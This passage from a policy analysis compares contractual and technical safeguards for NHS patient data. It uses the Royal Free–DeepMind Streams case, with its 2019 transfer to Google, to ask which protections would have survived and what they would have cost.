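| List of permitted companies | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
| Change-of-control clause | None | None | Some | Strong | Some |
| No-novation clause | None | None | Some | Some | Some |
| Enforcement by a patients' body | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
| Audit rights | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Fixed damages | Some | Some | Some | Some | None |
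| Deletion with proof | None | None | Some | Some | Some |
| Hospital-held keys | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Hospital-run environment | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Independent directors | Some | Some | None | None | None |
| Special share held by an outsider | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | None |

Contracts offer the least protection when the company becomes insolvent. A liquidator can abandon an unprofitable contract, and the hospital may then be just another creditor. Encryption keys held by the hospital and systems it runs itself protect data better because they still work if the company stops cooperating. But an insolvent supplier will not fix its software, so the app may stop working even though the patients' data is safe.

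A contract survives a change of management more easily, because the company remains bound whoever runs it. The Royal Free's purpose limit was a good example.

### Streams with stronger protections

Suppose the Royal Free had insisted on three extra protections in November 2016:

- Streams would run on the hospital's own servers, with outgoing connections blocked.
- Only DeepMind could have access, and any change would need the consent of a named patients' body.
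- DeepMind would give six months' notice before moving the Streams team, and the hospital could keep a working copy of the software.

DeepMind would then have had to warn the hospital and the patients' body well before the team moved. The engineers would have lost access on the day they became Google employees, unless the hospital and the patients' body had both agreed otherwise. The Palantir contract has a weaker version of this protection. Palantir needs consent to replace certain key staff, but not if they resign. An engineer who left DeepMind for a job at Google would presumably have resigned, so a clause like Palantir's would not have required consent.

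The patients' body would probably have agreed eventually, because doctors and nurses liked the app. It could have asked for concessions such as published contracts, an express ban on linking records to Google accounts, and a successor to the review panel. If it had refused, the hospital could have hired another firm to maintain its copy of the app. That would have been awkward but feasible, since Streams was a fairly simple program.

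Keeping the records at the hospital would have made the biggest difference. In 2019 Google would have taken over an app and some logins instead of about five years of patient records, and it could not have moved the records to its cloud. When Streams closed, the hospital could have cancelled the logins without needing Google to delete the main store of records.

With these terms and limits in place, three of the four readings of DeepMind's promise would probably have survived. Nobody could easily have joined the records to Google accounts, used them in Google's other products or stored them on Google's servers. Google staff would still have handled the records if the body representing patients had consented, which would have disappointed patients who wanted no Google involvement. The terms and limits would not have undone the original transfer in 2015.

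### What the protections cost

The hospital would have paid for all this. It would have needed servers, engineers and security staff it may not have had, and the launch of Streams in early 2017 might well have been delayed. If the app saved each nurse two hours a day, as the Royal Free's nurses reported, a nurse working four shifts a week would have lost about 200 hours over a six-month delay. A delay could also have harmed patients whose kidney injuries staff would have spotted sooner with the app.

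Suppliers might also refuse to sign. A hospital paying almost nothing for a product, as the Royal Free was, is in a weak position to demand £16 million in fixed damages. Small companies may be unable to insure against such terms, which could leave hospitals choosing among a few very large companies that can afford the risk, often the ones patients worry about most.

Lock-in weakens every exit right. NHS England can end its contract with Palantir at any time, but the government has decided that it needs until 2029 to replace the company. A hospital that wants its change-of-control clause to be a credible threat has to spend money on preparations long before it needs to leave, by keeping its data in standard formats and its own staff trained on the system. Hospital-run systems also create lock-in, because the hospital comes to depend on its engineers and server suppliers.

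A list of permitted companies, notice before a team moves and a deletion certificate add perhaps a page to a contract, and a supplier that means to keep its promise has little reason to refuse them. A hospital-run environment costs far more than these terms, but the expense is easier to justify for 1.6 million medical records than for a staff rota app, and hospitals can reduce it by sharing one environment.
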